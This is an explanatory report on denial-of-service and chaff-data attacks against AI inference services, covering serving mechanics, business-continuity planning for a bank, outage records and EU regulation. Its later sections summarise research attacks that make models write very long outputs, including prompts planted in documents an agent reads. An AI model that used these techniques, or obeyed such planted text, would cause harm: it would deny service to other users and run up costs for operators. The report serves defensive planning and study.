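# Denial-of-service and chaff-data attacks on AI services: how they work and how to keep operating

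## How an AI service handles requests and what can overload it

A denial-of-service attack keeps legitimate users from a computer service by using up something the service needs, such as network bandwidth, processor time or memory. AI services face the same floods of traffic as any other website, but a single request can also trigger a large and variable amount of computation on scarce, expensive chips, so an attacker may need far fewer requests to do damage. Some attacks leave the machines running normally and take up the time of the people who review their output. Junk inputs to a fraud detector or a content filter can produce thousands of alerts that somebody has to read, which delays the review of real cases. Such inputs are called chaff data, after the foil strips that aircraft drop to fill a radar screen with false echoes.

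Both the operator and the customer of an AI service have to plan for attacks. The operator runs the trained model and its hardware. The customer is the person or organisation that uses the model, usually by sending requests to an inference endpoint, the network address where the model accepts inputs and returns outputs. A bank that runs its own fraud model is both operator and customer. A law firm that rents a chatbot is only a customer, so it has to keep working through failures it cannot inspect or repair.

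### The path of a request

The simplest case is an image classifier that a website uses to label uploaded photographs as acceptable or not. Each photograph arrives at the network edge, where traffic filters and a load balancer handle packets and connections. It then passes to a gateway, a program that checks the sender's credentials, applies any quota and rejects malformed files. If every accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip) is busy, the photograph waits in a queue. An accelerator then runs it through the neural network once, and the service returns the label to the sender. The chip doesn't need to keep anything about the request in memory afterwards. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), a mathematical study of overloaded servers, uses this difference to distinguish classifiers from language models.

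The software usually scales every photograph to the same dimensions, so each takes about the same amount of computation. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds and the chip handles one image at a time, it processes 100 images a second. Operators can therefore plan capacity mostly by counting requests.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the exceptions, where the amount of computation depends on the input. Many object detectors end by comparing overlapping candidate boxes and deleting duplicates. In common implementations, this work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, which depends on what is in the picture. Other networks stop early on easy inputs, so a hard input takes more computation than the average, and an operator who has measured only the average may not know how much more.

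The edge and gateway work in much the same way for a language model, but the amount of computation a request needs is open-ended. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and the usual unit of billing. In the first phase, prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of output. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and a single long prompt can saturate a graphics processor, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). The second phase, decode, writes the rest of the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. Memory speed usually limits decode, since every step rereads the model's weights (its learned numbers).

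*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 versions of openly available models on one and two small desktop machines. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 15 GiB of weights. The machine's memory delivers a nominal 273 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 59 milliseconds. With a single request in progress, the measured gap between tokens was 72 milliseconds, so most of the time went on moving weights and the arithmetic units were mostly idle.

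Servers use continuous batching so that one reading of the model's weights serves many requests. The server advances all the requests in a batch together, one token each per step, and admits a new request as soon as any other finishes. According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), the technique came from a system called Orca and is now common in serving software such as vLLM. On the desktop machine, it raised Llama's output from 13 tokens a second with one request to 131 at the peak. The drawback is that unrelated users share a chip at every step, so one user's request can slow another's.

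Users notice two delays, the time to first token and the gap between one token and the next. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. It includes any delay in admission, the queue for prefill and prefill itself. *Crossflow* (2026) also includes the time to move data between machines if a separate one does the decoding. Prompt length is a poor guide to either delay. Servers often keep the stored results of a conversation's earlier turns, so a long prompt that begins with those turns may need less new computation than a shorter, entirely new one. *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving from this reuse at up to about 90% of the cost per token.

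### The KV cache

Those stored results are the KV cache, the accelerator memory that holds a request's context while the model generates its output. For every token so far, each layer of the network keeps a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that later tokens consult. Without them the model would have to reprocess the entire text at every step. The memory per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

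The 2 stands for the key and the value. Each layer stores keys and values in parallel sets called key-value heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains within a head. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for each token. If 20 GiB of accelerator memory remains after loading the weights, the cache can hold 163,840 tokens, enough for 20 requests of 8,192 tokens each.

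These are the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the formula can be tested. Bhimani and colleagues found that one desktop machine with 128 GB of memory could hold 72 simultaneous requests of 8,704 tokens each. According to the formula, those requests need 76.5 GiB, which is about what one would expect to be left after subtracting the weights and a safety margin from the machine's memory.

Other designs need much less memory. With compressed weights and a one-byte cache, the same Llama model had room for 164 such requests. A hybrid model that replaces most of its attention layers with a fixed-size memory had room for 899 at the same precision. An operator should do this calculation for the model in service and repeat it whenever the model changes.

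The cache also grows while a request runs, which makes overload harder to predict. Modern servers allocate cache memory in small blocks, typically of 16 to 32 tokens, as the text gets longer. Suppose the 20 GiB server above receives requests with prompts of 2,048 tokens. Exactly 80 fit at that size. If all 80 grow to 8,192 tokens, they need four times the available memory, and the cache overflows as soon as one of them needs a new block. The server must then evict some requests, discarding their caches and recomputing them later.

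*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* proves that this cycle of admission, growth and eviction can reduce a server's throughput by up to half. The bound applies to a bad case, in which the server has a permanent backlog, all requests are the same length, and replies are long compared with their prompts. A mixture of lengths often helps, because requests then release their memory at different times. Reserving memory for the longest possible reply would prevent eviction but leave much of the chip idle on ordinary days.

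### Why delay climbs near full load

Even with ample memory, a server slows down well before it reaches capacity. In the simplest queue model, jobs arrive at random moments, one server handles them in order of arrival, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. The mean response time, including waiting, is then the average service time multiplied by 1/(1 − utilisation), where utilisation is the fraction of time the server is busy. A job takes an average of 2 service times at 50% utilisation, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. An attacker who pushes utilisation from 80% to 95% therefore adds less than a fifth to the server's work but quadruples the mean response time.

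Response times also depend on how much job lengths vary. In *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) compare these figures with a case in which most jobs are short and a few are very long. In that case, the mean response time is 13 service times at 80% utilisation and 58 at 95%, because short jobs get stuck behind long ones.

Utilisation is the arrival rate multiplied by the average work per request, so an attacker can raise it by increasing either one. If a server is at 80% utilisation and one request in every hundred is replaced with one that takes twenty times as much work, the average work per request rises by 19%. This raises utilisation to just over 95% without changing the number of requests. To get the same result with ordinary requests, the attacker would have to send 19% more traffic, which somebody might notice.

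When demand exceeds capacity, the queue keeps growing, so the delay never stabilizes. Ten minutes at 110% of capacity leaves one minute of unfinished work. If demand then falls to 80%, the server needs another five minutes to clear that backlog with its spare 20%.

This curve is too simple to forecast a language model's latency. A real server works on dozens of requests at once, its speed depends on the batch, and pausing a request means keeping, moving or recomputing its cache. Mitzenmacher and Shahout leave these complications, among others, as open problems. Several of them make delays worse. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) points out that a shortage of memory can lower the serving rate, so capacity may shrink just as demand peaks. The curve's shape is still the right basis for planning, and it is a reason to keep some spare capacity.

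An operator who watches only throughput and error rates can miss an overload. Throughput counts everything the machine produces, while goodput is the rate of legitimate requests completed in time to be useful. Bhimani and colleagues tested 47 combinations of model and machine with up to 64 requests in progress. They counted a request toward goodput only if its first token came within 3 seconds and later tokens arrived on average no more than 100 milliseconds apart. At 64 requests, the heaviest load they tried, goodput was zero in all 47 combinations, but throughput was at its highest in 43 of them. None of the 272,630 requests analyzed failed, so the error rate would not have revealed the problem either.

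Responses missed the target mostly because of the gap between tokens and seldom because of the wait for the first one. Data-centre chips have faster memory and would reach this point at a different load, and a patient user might accept 200 milliseconds. But an operator who tracks only total output could easily miss the same collapse on better hardware.

### Kinds of attack

Security specialists separate attacks on availability from attacks on integrity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an availability attack as deliberate interference that denies other users timely and reliable access. An integrity attack makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. The two need different monitoring, because an input built to waste computation may leave the model's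 answer correct, as Gu and colleagues stress, and an accuracy check would not catch it.

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, is the most detailed public list of techniques. Its entry Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) covers floods of requests and inputs that demand heavy, useless computation. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), which others call denial of wallet, means making the victim pay for useless work. Since March 2026, that entry has had sub-techniques. Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000) are ordinary requests in great numbers. Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) are fewer, but each takes a lot of computation, for instance because it forces a very long output. Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) means steering an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, into needless and expensive actions. Spamming AI System with Chaff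 Data (AML.T0046) covers junk data that increases the number of detections, and floods of minor agent actions that need human approval.

These entries overlap. The same burst of traffic could fall under T0029 if the attacker wanted to cause downtime, or T0034 if they wanted to cause a large bill, and the victim may never learn which. Sorting attacks by the resource they exhaust is more useful for planning.

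| Attack | What runs out first | What the defender's figures show | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | Bandwidth, connection tables | Huge traffic, little of it reaching the model | None specific to it |
| Flood of ordinary queries | Queue space, accelerator time | Many requests, each of normal cost | T0029, T0034.000 |
| Few costly queries | Accelerator time, KV cache | Normal request count, high cost per request | T0029, T0034.001 |
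| Denial of wallet | Budget or quota | Rising spend, perhaps with normal response times | T0034 and its sub-techniques |
| Chaff data | Reviewers' hours | Rising alerts and a growing backlog of cases | T0046 |

Operators can handle a network flood at the network edge with the usual remedies, filtering and spare bandwidth. These do little against queries that require heavy computation, which are well-formed, of ordinary size and few in number. Such queries are usually measured by their amplification factor, the load an attack causes divided by the load of a stated ordinary case. Gu and colleagues want the ordinary case to be the median of comparable harmless inputs on the same model and hardware, because an unusually light comparison can make any attack look dramatic. If comparable requests produce 250 tokens and a hostile one produces 8,000, the factor is 32 in tokens. The factor in delay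 may be quite different, and measured effects vary widely.

A denial-of-wallet attack is meant to run up the owner's bill. Someone who steals an access key to use a model for free also runs up the bill, but wants the output, and MITRE classifies that separately as resource hijacking. Chaff is harder to classify. Each wrong detection it causes is a model error, which looks like an integrity failure, but the attack harms availability by overloading the people who check the detections. Adding accelerators does not help these reviewers, and might add to their overload by delivering alerts faster.

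It is uncertain how often these attacks happen in practice. MITRE grades its entries by maturity, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized", which means the technique has been seen in real incidents. It rates T0029 as Demonstrated, and T0034, its sub-techniques and T0046 as only Feasible. Those grades partly reflect what people have reported, so a low grade is weak evidence that an attack is rare. MITRE (2026) has moved the catalogue to monthly releases, so a plan that cites an entry should give the version (the entries cited here are from 2026.07). A successful product launch can overload a service in the same way as an attack, so a plan should not depend on proving malice.

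### The operator's problem and the customer's

Suppose a shop's public chatbot passes each question to a model that another company runs. An attacker who floods the chatbot uses up the shop's allowance, and real visitors get error messages. The model operator's machines may be unaffected, and under pay-per-token pricing the operator earns money from the attacker's requests. *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, from FINOS, an open-source body for the finance industry, describes the damage to customers like the shop as exhausted token budgets, throttling and unplanned costs. With a flat subscription or a free tier, the operator bears the cost of the extra computation instead.

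An attacker with a separate account can also overload the operator, which slows the shop's chatbot even though the shop's own traffic is normal. The shop can measure its response times, errors and spending, but it cannot see the operator's queue or cache, so it cannot tell an attack from a fault or a busy afternoon. The operator has all of this information but does not know which requests matter most to the shop unless the shop has arranged to mark them.

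Automatic scaling rents more machines as demand rises. This protects response times during a flood, at least while spare machines are available, but leaves whoever pays for the machines with a larger bill. A hard spending limit protects the budget, but the service goes down when the money runs out. Either setting can be reasonable, depending on which uses of the service can tolerate an interruption.

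## Deciding which AI uses must keep running

If a spending limit shuts down an AI service overnight, the result could be disastrous or go unnoticed, depending on what the service is used for. Planners identify the uses that matter through a business impact analysis, which studies what an organisation loses, hour by hour, when one of its functions stops. The results also help the organisation decide how much to spend on spare capacity, second suppliers and standby staff.

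### The method

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method for US federal agencies. It is Revision 1 of NIST's Special Publication 800-34 and is still the current version. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, covers similar material for any kind of organisation. The current edition dates from 2019, and ISO (2024) added an amendment on climate action. A third edition is in preparation. Voting on the committee draft closed on 10 May 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, so a plan written now should cite the 2019 edition and its amendment.

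The analysis starts with a list of the organisation's functions, such as screening card payments, rather than its systems. The planner then traces everything each function depends on, including data, hardware, suppliers and people. Card screening, for example, depends on the fraud model. Next, the planner estimates the harm from outages of different lengths, such as 15 minutes, two hours or a day. ISO 22301 requires the organisation to define the types of harm it will count, such as lost money or breached legal duties, and to assess how they grow over time.

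Managers use these estimates to set four objectives. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest disruption they will accept, taking all its effects into account (ISO 22301 calls it the maximum tolerable period of disruption). The recovery time objective, or RTO, is how soon they plan to have the function working again. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because, as Swanson and colleagues point out, the organisation also needs time to process the work that piled up. The recovery point objective, or RPO, is how much recent data they can accept losing, expressed as time. An RPO of one hour means that the latest backup can never be more than an hour old. The minimum acceptable service is the smallest or crudest version of the function that would be acceptable during a disruption.

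An AI service can be running and still be useless. In tests by Bhimani and colleagues, goodput fell to zero although no request failed. The RTO clock should therefore stop only when a stated share of legitimate requests finish in time, which may be well after the endpoint starts responding. The RPO should cover conversation records, transaction histories and the exact version and settings of the model. It doesn't need to cover the KV cache, because the server can recompute it.

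### Three uses at one bank

A medium-sized European bank might use AI for three things. A chatbot answers customers' questions with a model that another company runs. A fraud model on the bank's own hardware checks each card payment before the bank approves it. The bank's 200 programmers use a coding assistant from the same company that runs the chatbot's model. The figures here are illustrative, and a real bank would take them from its own records.

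Tracing the dependencies shows that the chatbot and the coding assistant share one account with the provider, and therefore one quota. An attacker who runs up the chatbot's usage could cut off the programmers too, and a coding agent stuck in a loop could stop the chatbot. Fraud screening depends on a live feed of payments, each customer's recent history, and the analysts who review what the model flags. If junk alerts fill the analysts' day, fraud screening fails even though the model is working.

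At peak times the bank handles 36,000 card payments an hour. One in a thousand is fraudulent, and these average €150 each, so attempted fraud totals €5,400 an hour. The model stops 70% of it, so an hour without the model costs an extra €3,780. Criminals who notice the gap will try more payments, and the planner assumes ten times as many, which raises the loss to €37,800 an hour. Refusing every payment would avoid the loss but leave thousands of customers unable to pay at shop tills. The managers will accept a loss of €10,000 from any one outage. At the higher rate the bank reaches that in just under 16 minutes, so it sets the maximum tolerable downtime without any screening at 15 minutes.

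Fixed rules, such as refusing large payments from countries the customer has never visited, can serve as the minimum acceptable service. The rules stop 40% of fraud, so using them costs an extra €1,620 an hour once fraud is back at its normal level. If the bank switches to the rules within five minutes, it loses up to €3,150 before the switch. The remaining €6,850 covers a little over four hours on rules alone. The RTO is therefore five minutes for switching to the rules and three hours for restoring the model, which leaves some margin.

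When the chatbot fails, 210 customers an hour phone the call centre instead. The staff can take only 60 extra calls an hour, so the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After two hours, 300 people are waiting, and once the chatbot is back, the staff need five more hours to clear the backlog. A two-hour failure therefore disrupts customers for seven hours. The managers will accept eight hours of disruption, so two hours is a reasonable RTO.

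The coding assistant saves each programmer about half an hour a day, so a day's outage means 100 fewer hours of work get done. Much of that work is probably delayed rather than lost. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when automated traders release new programs and when those programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by a third. By the third day after, it was somewhat above normal, though that rise could be chance. Over the four days, it was down by about 15%. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

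The bank can accept three working days without the assistant and sets the assistant's RTO at two. But the engineers who would repair the fraud model may have come to rely on the assistant. If they cannot do the repair without it, the assistant also needs the fraud model's three-hour RTO.

| Use | Maximum tolerable downtime | RTO | RPO | Minimum acceptable service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | 15 minutes with no screening, about 4 hours on rules alone | 5 minutes for the rules, 3 hours for the model | 1 minute of payment history | Fixed rules check every payment |
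| Customer chatbot | 8 hours, including the backlog | 2 hours | 15 minutes of conversations | Stock answers, and a person for lost or stolen cards |
| Coding assistant | 3 working days | 2 working days | 1 day of chat history | None |

The payment history has the shortest RPO because both the rules and the model detect sudden bursts of spending, which they would miss with stale data. The chatbot's records matter because a customer may have used the chatbot to report a lost card. The programmers' code has its own backups, so losing the assistant's chat history would only be a nuisance.

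The bank can also use these objectives to set spending limits. The coding assistant can have a hard limit, since stopping it until morning does little harm. The chatbot needs a separate account and an alarm that goes off well before the money runs out. The fraud model runs on the bank's own machines and has no usage bill to cap.

The company that runs the chatbot's model should do the same analysis for its own functions, including the model, logins and billing. It can estimate the harm to its customers only if they have told it what they use the model for.

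### How often AI services fail

Without a fallback, the bank could be sure of meeting its two-hour objective for the chatbot only if the provider always recovered within two hours. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the status reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. The median incident lasted about an hour, but a quarter of OpenAI's incidents and a sixth of Anthropic's lasted more than three hours, and between 6% and 8% of each company's lasted more than a day. The median gap between consecutive incidents was about two days for ChatGPT, Claude and the two companies' APIs (the interfaces through which customers' software reaches the models).

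Those durations overstate the time users spent without service, because they run until the company declared the incident over. For ChatGPT, about two-thirds of that time was spent checking that a fix had worked. Many incidents were also minor. Even so, a bank that waited for its provider to recover would miss a two-hour objective fairly often.

Wu's newer data, from January 2025 to October 2026, cover 5,868 incidents at 30 providers, 17 of which develop their own models. Wu counted 709 disruptions to developers' services at those 17 that lasted between one and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of them, or about 14 a month, with an average length of 2.8 hours. OpenAI had 175, or about eight a month, averaging 5.1 hours. A customer would notice only some of these disruptions, because each may affect only a single model or tool.

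Providers' own uptime figures look much better. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.94% uptime for its APIs over the previous 90 days and Anthropic reported 99.5%, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. That means downtime of at most 0.5%, whereas Wu's disruptions add up to between 5% and 6% of the hours in the study for each company, if overlapping ones are counted separately. The two sets of figures cover different periods and use different counting methods. Uptime figures average over many models and types of customer, and Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. A planner should treat the published percentage as the best case.

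An uptime percentage is also the wrong measure for checking an RTO. ChatGPT's figure on the same date was 99.64%, or just under eight hours of downtime in the quarter. That total could come from about sixteen half-hour outages, each within the bank's two-hour objective, or from a single outage that far exceeds it. The planner needs the length of each incident, which the status pages usually provide.

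The longest incidents do the most damage, and they are easy to miss in an average. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), which covers 215 services of many kinds, gives a median duration of about 90 minutes but also describes a 50-hour networking failure at Microsoft's Azure cloud and a 22-day capacity shortage at Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Incidents this long could make the bank miss its two-day objective for the coding assistant. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, which is from early evening until after midnight for a bank in central Europe, when its call centre may have few staff on duty.

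It is harder to say whether reliability is getting worse. Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted days when users' reports about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives totals across four services of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Claude had drawn almost no reports in early 2025, so part of the increase may reflect more users. Most of its problems coincided with surges in demand, new model releases and general instability. Some failures also hit several providers within the same hours, as happened on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no confirmed common cause for those outages.

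### Attacks on record

Wu found that vendors give no cause in 95% of their status reports. When they did name a cause for a developer disruption, it was a failure at a cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a new release or changed setting in 20%, too little capacity in 19%, a software bug in 15% and network routing in 14%. All other causes, including any attacks, make up the remaining 5%. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four categories, none of which is specific to attacks.

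The best-documented attack on an AI service hit OpenAI in November 2023, when ChatGPT and the company's API failed repeatedly over three days. The Stack reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first blamed interest in new features "far outpacing our expectations". According to the company's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), OpenAI said it was investigating at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November and announced a fix 38 minutes later. The outages continued, and at 19:49 OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service, attack comes from many machines at once. OpenAI closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, 25 hours after it began.

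The group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* put the group's message at 15:05 on 8 November, almost five hours before OpenAI first used its status page to mention an attack. So the group was not just repeating OpenAI's explanation, though it could have been taking credit for an outage that anyone could see. OpenAI did not name an attacker in its log. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, treated the attack as confirmed in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), but OpenAI's own wording was less firm. The Stack described the group as Russian, but in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it.

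DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025 and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", but didn't name an attacker. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so it was also facing a huge rise in ordinary demand. XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, reported that two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) had joined the attack on 30 January. XLab monitors the commands that botnets receive, which is better evidence than an attacker's claim on Telegram, but it identifies only the machines and not who hired them. The botnets also joined three days after the first disruption, so they can't explain it.

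In both cases the company was already struggling with record demand. Engineers can also mistake an attack for legitimate demand, or the reverse. According to The Stack, OpenAI's engineers took the legitimate traffic at ChatGPT's launch for an attack.

Figures on attack traffic come mainly from companies that sell protection against it. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, found that web-based DDoS traffic against generative AI companies rose by up to 347% month on month in September 2025, to about four and a half times the previous month's level. This was the largest increase in a sample of leading services, and the report gives no absolute numbers, so readers cannot convert it into a count of attacks.

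Cloudflare (2026) stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks across all its customers in the third quarter of 2026, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes. Its report for that quarter gives no separate figure for AI companies. But in its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) warns that services may need hours or days to recover fully from a short burst.

These data are not enough to estimate how often attacks take AI services down. If all of the unexplained 5% in Wu's figures were attacks, and the incidents without a published cause resembled the others, Anthropic and OpenAI together would have had about one attack a month that caused an outage of an hour or more. But a company may have reasons to keep an attack quiet, and some incidents attributed to "too little capacity" may have been attacks that nobody recognised. Outage records also leave out attacks that the defences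 absorbed. There is even less evidence for resource-intensive queries and chaff, both of which MITRE still rates as only Feasible.

The bank can plan without that number, because its chatbot needs a fallback for ordinary faults anyway. Based on the OpenAI incident, 25 hours is a sensible length for an attack scenario. That is three times the chatbot's maximum tolerable downtime, so the bank must be able to keep using stock answers and extra call-centre staff into a second day.

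### What the law requires

European law requires many organisations to plan for continuity but lets them set most of the numerical targets themselves. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, but sets no uptime or recovery time. It also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its performance.

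These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Even then, none of the bank's three uses is likely to count as high-risk. The list covers credit scoring but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

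NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires them to have measures for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery, and to manage the risks from their suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so the details vary.

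NIS2 covers cloud and data-centre companies but has no separate category for AI developers. A company that runs models for others would be covered if, for instance, its service counts as cloud computing. The European Commission's detailed rules for cloud providers require a business impact analysis. Under those rules, an incident is significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

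The bank itself comes under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025. It replaces the equivalent NIS2 duties and is the most specific of the three laws. Article 11 requires the bank to carry out a business impact analysis that covers dependencies on outside suppliers, and to test its continuity plans at least once a year. Article 12 requires recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. The bank chooses the values, but it must consider whether the function is "critical or important", which broadly means that its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance.

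The same test determines how strict a supplier's contract must be. For a critical or important function, the contract must set precise performance targets and require the supplier to maintain and test contingency plans. The bank also needs a plan for leaving that supplier. More than two hours of downtime in a service that supports such a function meets one of the thresholds for a major incident, which the bank must report to its supervisor.

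Fraud screening almost certainly qualifies, though in this case the bank runs the model itself. The coding assistant probably does not. The chatbot might, particularly if customers use it to report stolen cards. Whatever the bank decides, it should try to get recovery targets for the chatbot into the contract, because the bank's two-hour objective does not bind the provider.

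## How a few costly requests can slow an inference endpoint

A few requests that need heavy computation might be enough to slow an inference endpoint. Researchers have shown many times that a single request can make a model do ten or more times its usual work, but they disagree about how much this delays other users on the same server. According to one study, an operator should worry about ten hostile requests a minute, but according to another, long replies do little harm to other users until the server's memory is nearly full.

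### From sponge examples to long reasoning

Many programs are fast on typical inputs but very slow on a few unusual ones, so an attacker who finds those can tie up a machine with little traffic. *Speedbumps* (2026) links slowdown attacks on AI models to this older problem. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2021 with sponge examples, inputs chosen to use as much energy and time as possible. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves them few to skip. In text models, it also increases the number of tokens to process. Sponge examples affected text models more than image models. Gu and colleagues report a roughly thirtyfold effect on language models, and a translation system whose response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

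A chatbot keeps writing until it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as finished, or reaches the operator's length limit. Later attacks therefore try to delay that token. According to Gu and colleagues, one such attack, Engorgio, made open models write 2 to 13 times as much as usual when its designers could inspect the model's internals. Prompts prepared on one model and reused on a related one made replies only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as usual.

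*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for comparing such attacks. Its over-generation factor is the number of tokens in the reply divided by the model's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. On Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft, one automatic search method averaged 1.39 and another averaged 2.70, with wide variation between trials. The second method reached the generation limit 46% of the time. The factor measures how far a reply runs on, but not how it compares with an ordinary reply or whether other users had to wait.

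Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so an attacker can send a short question that leads to thousands of tokens of output. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including since-replaced versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Their attack prompts produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as harmless questions did.

That comparison depends heavily on the choice of harmless questions. On Qwen3-32B, an open model, the attack produced replies of about 19,700 tokens. Short factual questions produced about 1,400, but problems from a high-school mathematics competition produced about 12,700. The amplification factor is 14 against the factual questions and only 1.6 against the mathematics problems. A class of students doing homework could load a server in much the same way, so an operator cannot assume that every long reply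 is an attack.

How much an attack lengthens replies also depends on the model. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made a small DeepSeek reasoning model write 31.5 times as much as usual on simple arithmetic problems. The average reply grew from 424 tokens to 13,346, and the time to produce it from 4.7 seconds to 105. On the larger QwQ-32B, the same method only tripled the length. An operator who changes models should therefore measure the effect again.

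The person who sends a request that takes a lot of computation may be innocent. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that plant text in public documents, which a model then reads while answering someone else's question. One such attack, OverThink, increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct. Blocking suspicious accounts would not stop it. An agent that calls tools repeatedly can increase the computation further.

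A reply of ordinary length can also be slow. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. This saves time only when the main model accepts the guesses, so an input that causes frequent rejections removes the speedup. *Speedbumps* treats this as a separate weakness from long output. An operator who tracks only the number of tokens could miss this slowdown.

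### Two results that seem to conflict

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, reports that prompts of this kind can cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and sometimes stop the service altogether. The attacks needed no more than ten requests a minute, which is within the limits that many commercial services set.

In one test on their own servers, the researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, and sent it 100 hostile prompts at ten a minute. They ran the model with Transformers, a general-purpose library that isn't designed to serve many users at once. Each prompt kept the machine working for about four minutes, so some 40 replies were soon in progress at the same time. Memory use on the busiest card rose from under 4 GB to 8 GB. After the 80th prompt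 the memory ran out, and many requests failed or timed out.

The origin of the 1% figure is less clear. The paper's introduction links it to a server with 16 of Huawei's Ascend chips that received five requests a minute, but the detailed results come from the four Nvidia cards and another server with eight Ascend chips.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models, including ones from Google and OpenAI, but measured only the length of the replies. They capped each reply at 4,096 tokens and avoided straining the services. Their study shows that commercial models will write very long replies and that a small private server can collapse, but not that a commercial service would collapse. Prompts prepared for one model tended to fail on unrelated ones, where most replies stayed under 800 tokens.

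Liu and colleagues found a slowdown similar to the collapse in *ThinkTrap* when they simulated an attack. When one request in ten was hostile, the server completed 4.28 harmless requests a minute instead of 8.52, and the hostile requests took up 64% of its computing time. But unlike on servers that use continuous batching, each request in the simulation occupied all eight of the server's graphics processors until it finished, while the others waited.

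In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), Wang, Fan and colleagues tested a long-output attack on vLLM, which does use continuous batching. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory, and set the batch size to 16. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

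### What continuous batching protects

How much one long request slows the others depends largely on how the server batches them. Suppose a batch has 16 places. With static batching, the older method, the server finishes the whole batch before starting another, so one 10,000-token reply delays every request in the next batch. With continuous batching, the long reply occupies one place while new requests take the other 15 as they become free.

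Wang and colleagues calculate that each hostile request delays a new request, on average, by at most the hostile request's prefill time divided by the number of places. With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, that limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the reply to the hostile request is. The calculation assumes that the server has spare memory and is less than about 94% busy (1 − 1/16).

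Even then, long replies slow everyone's output a little, because the chip has to read the KV caches of all the requests in the batch at every step. In this test, the gap between tokens grew by 5 milliseconds, or about 7%.

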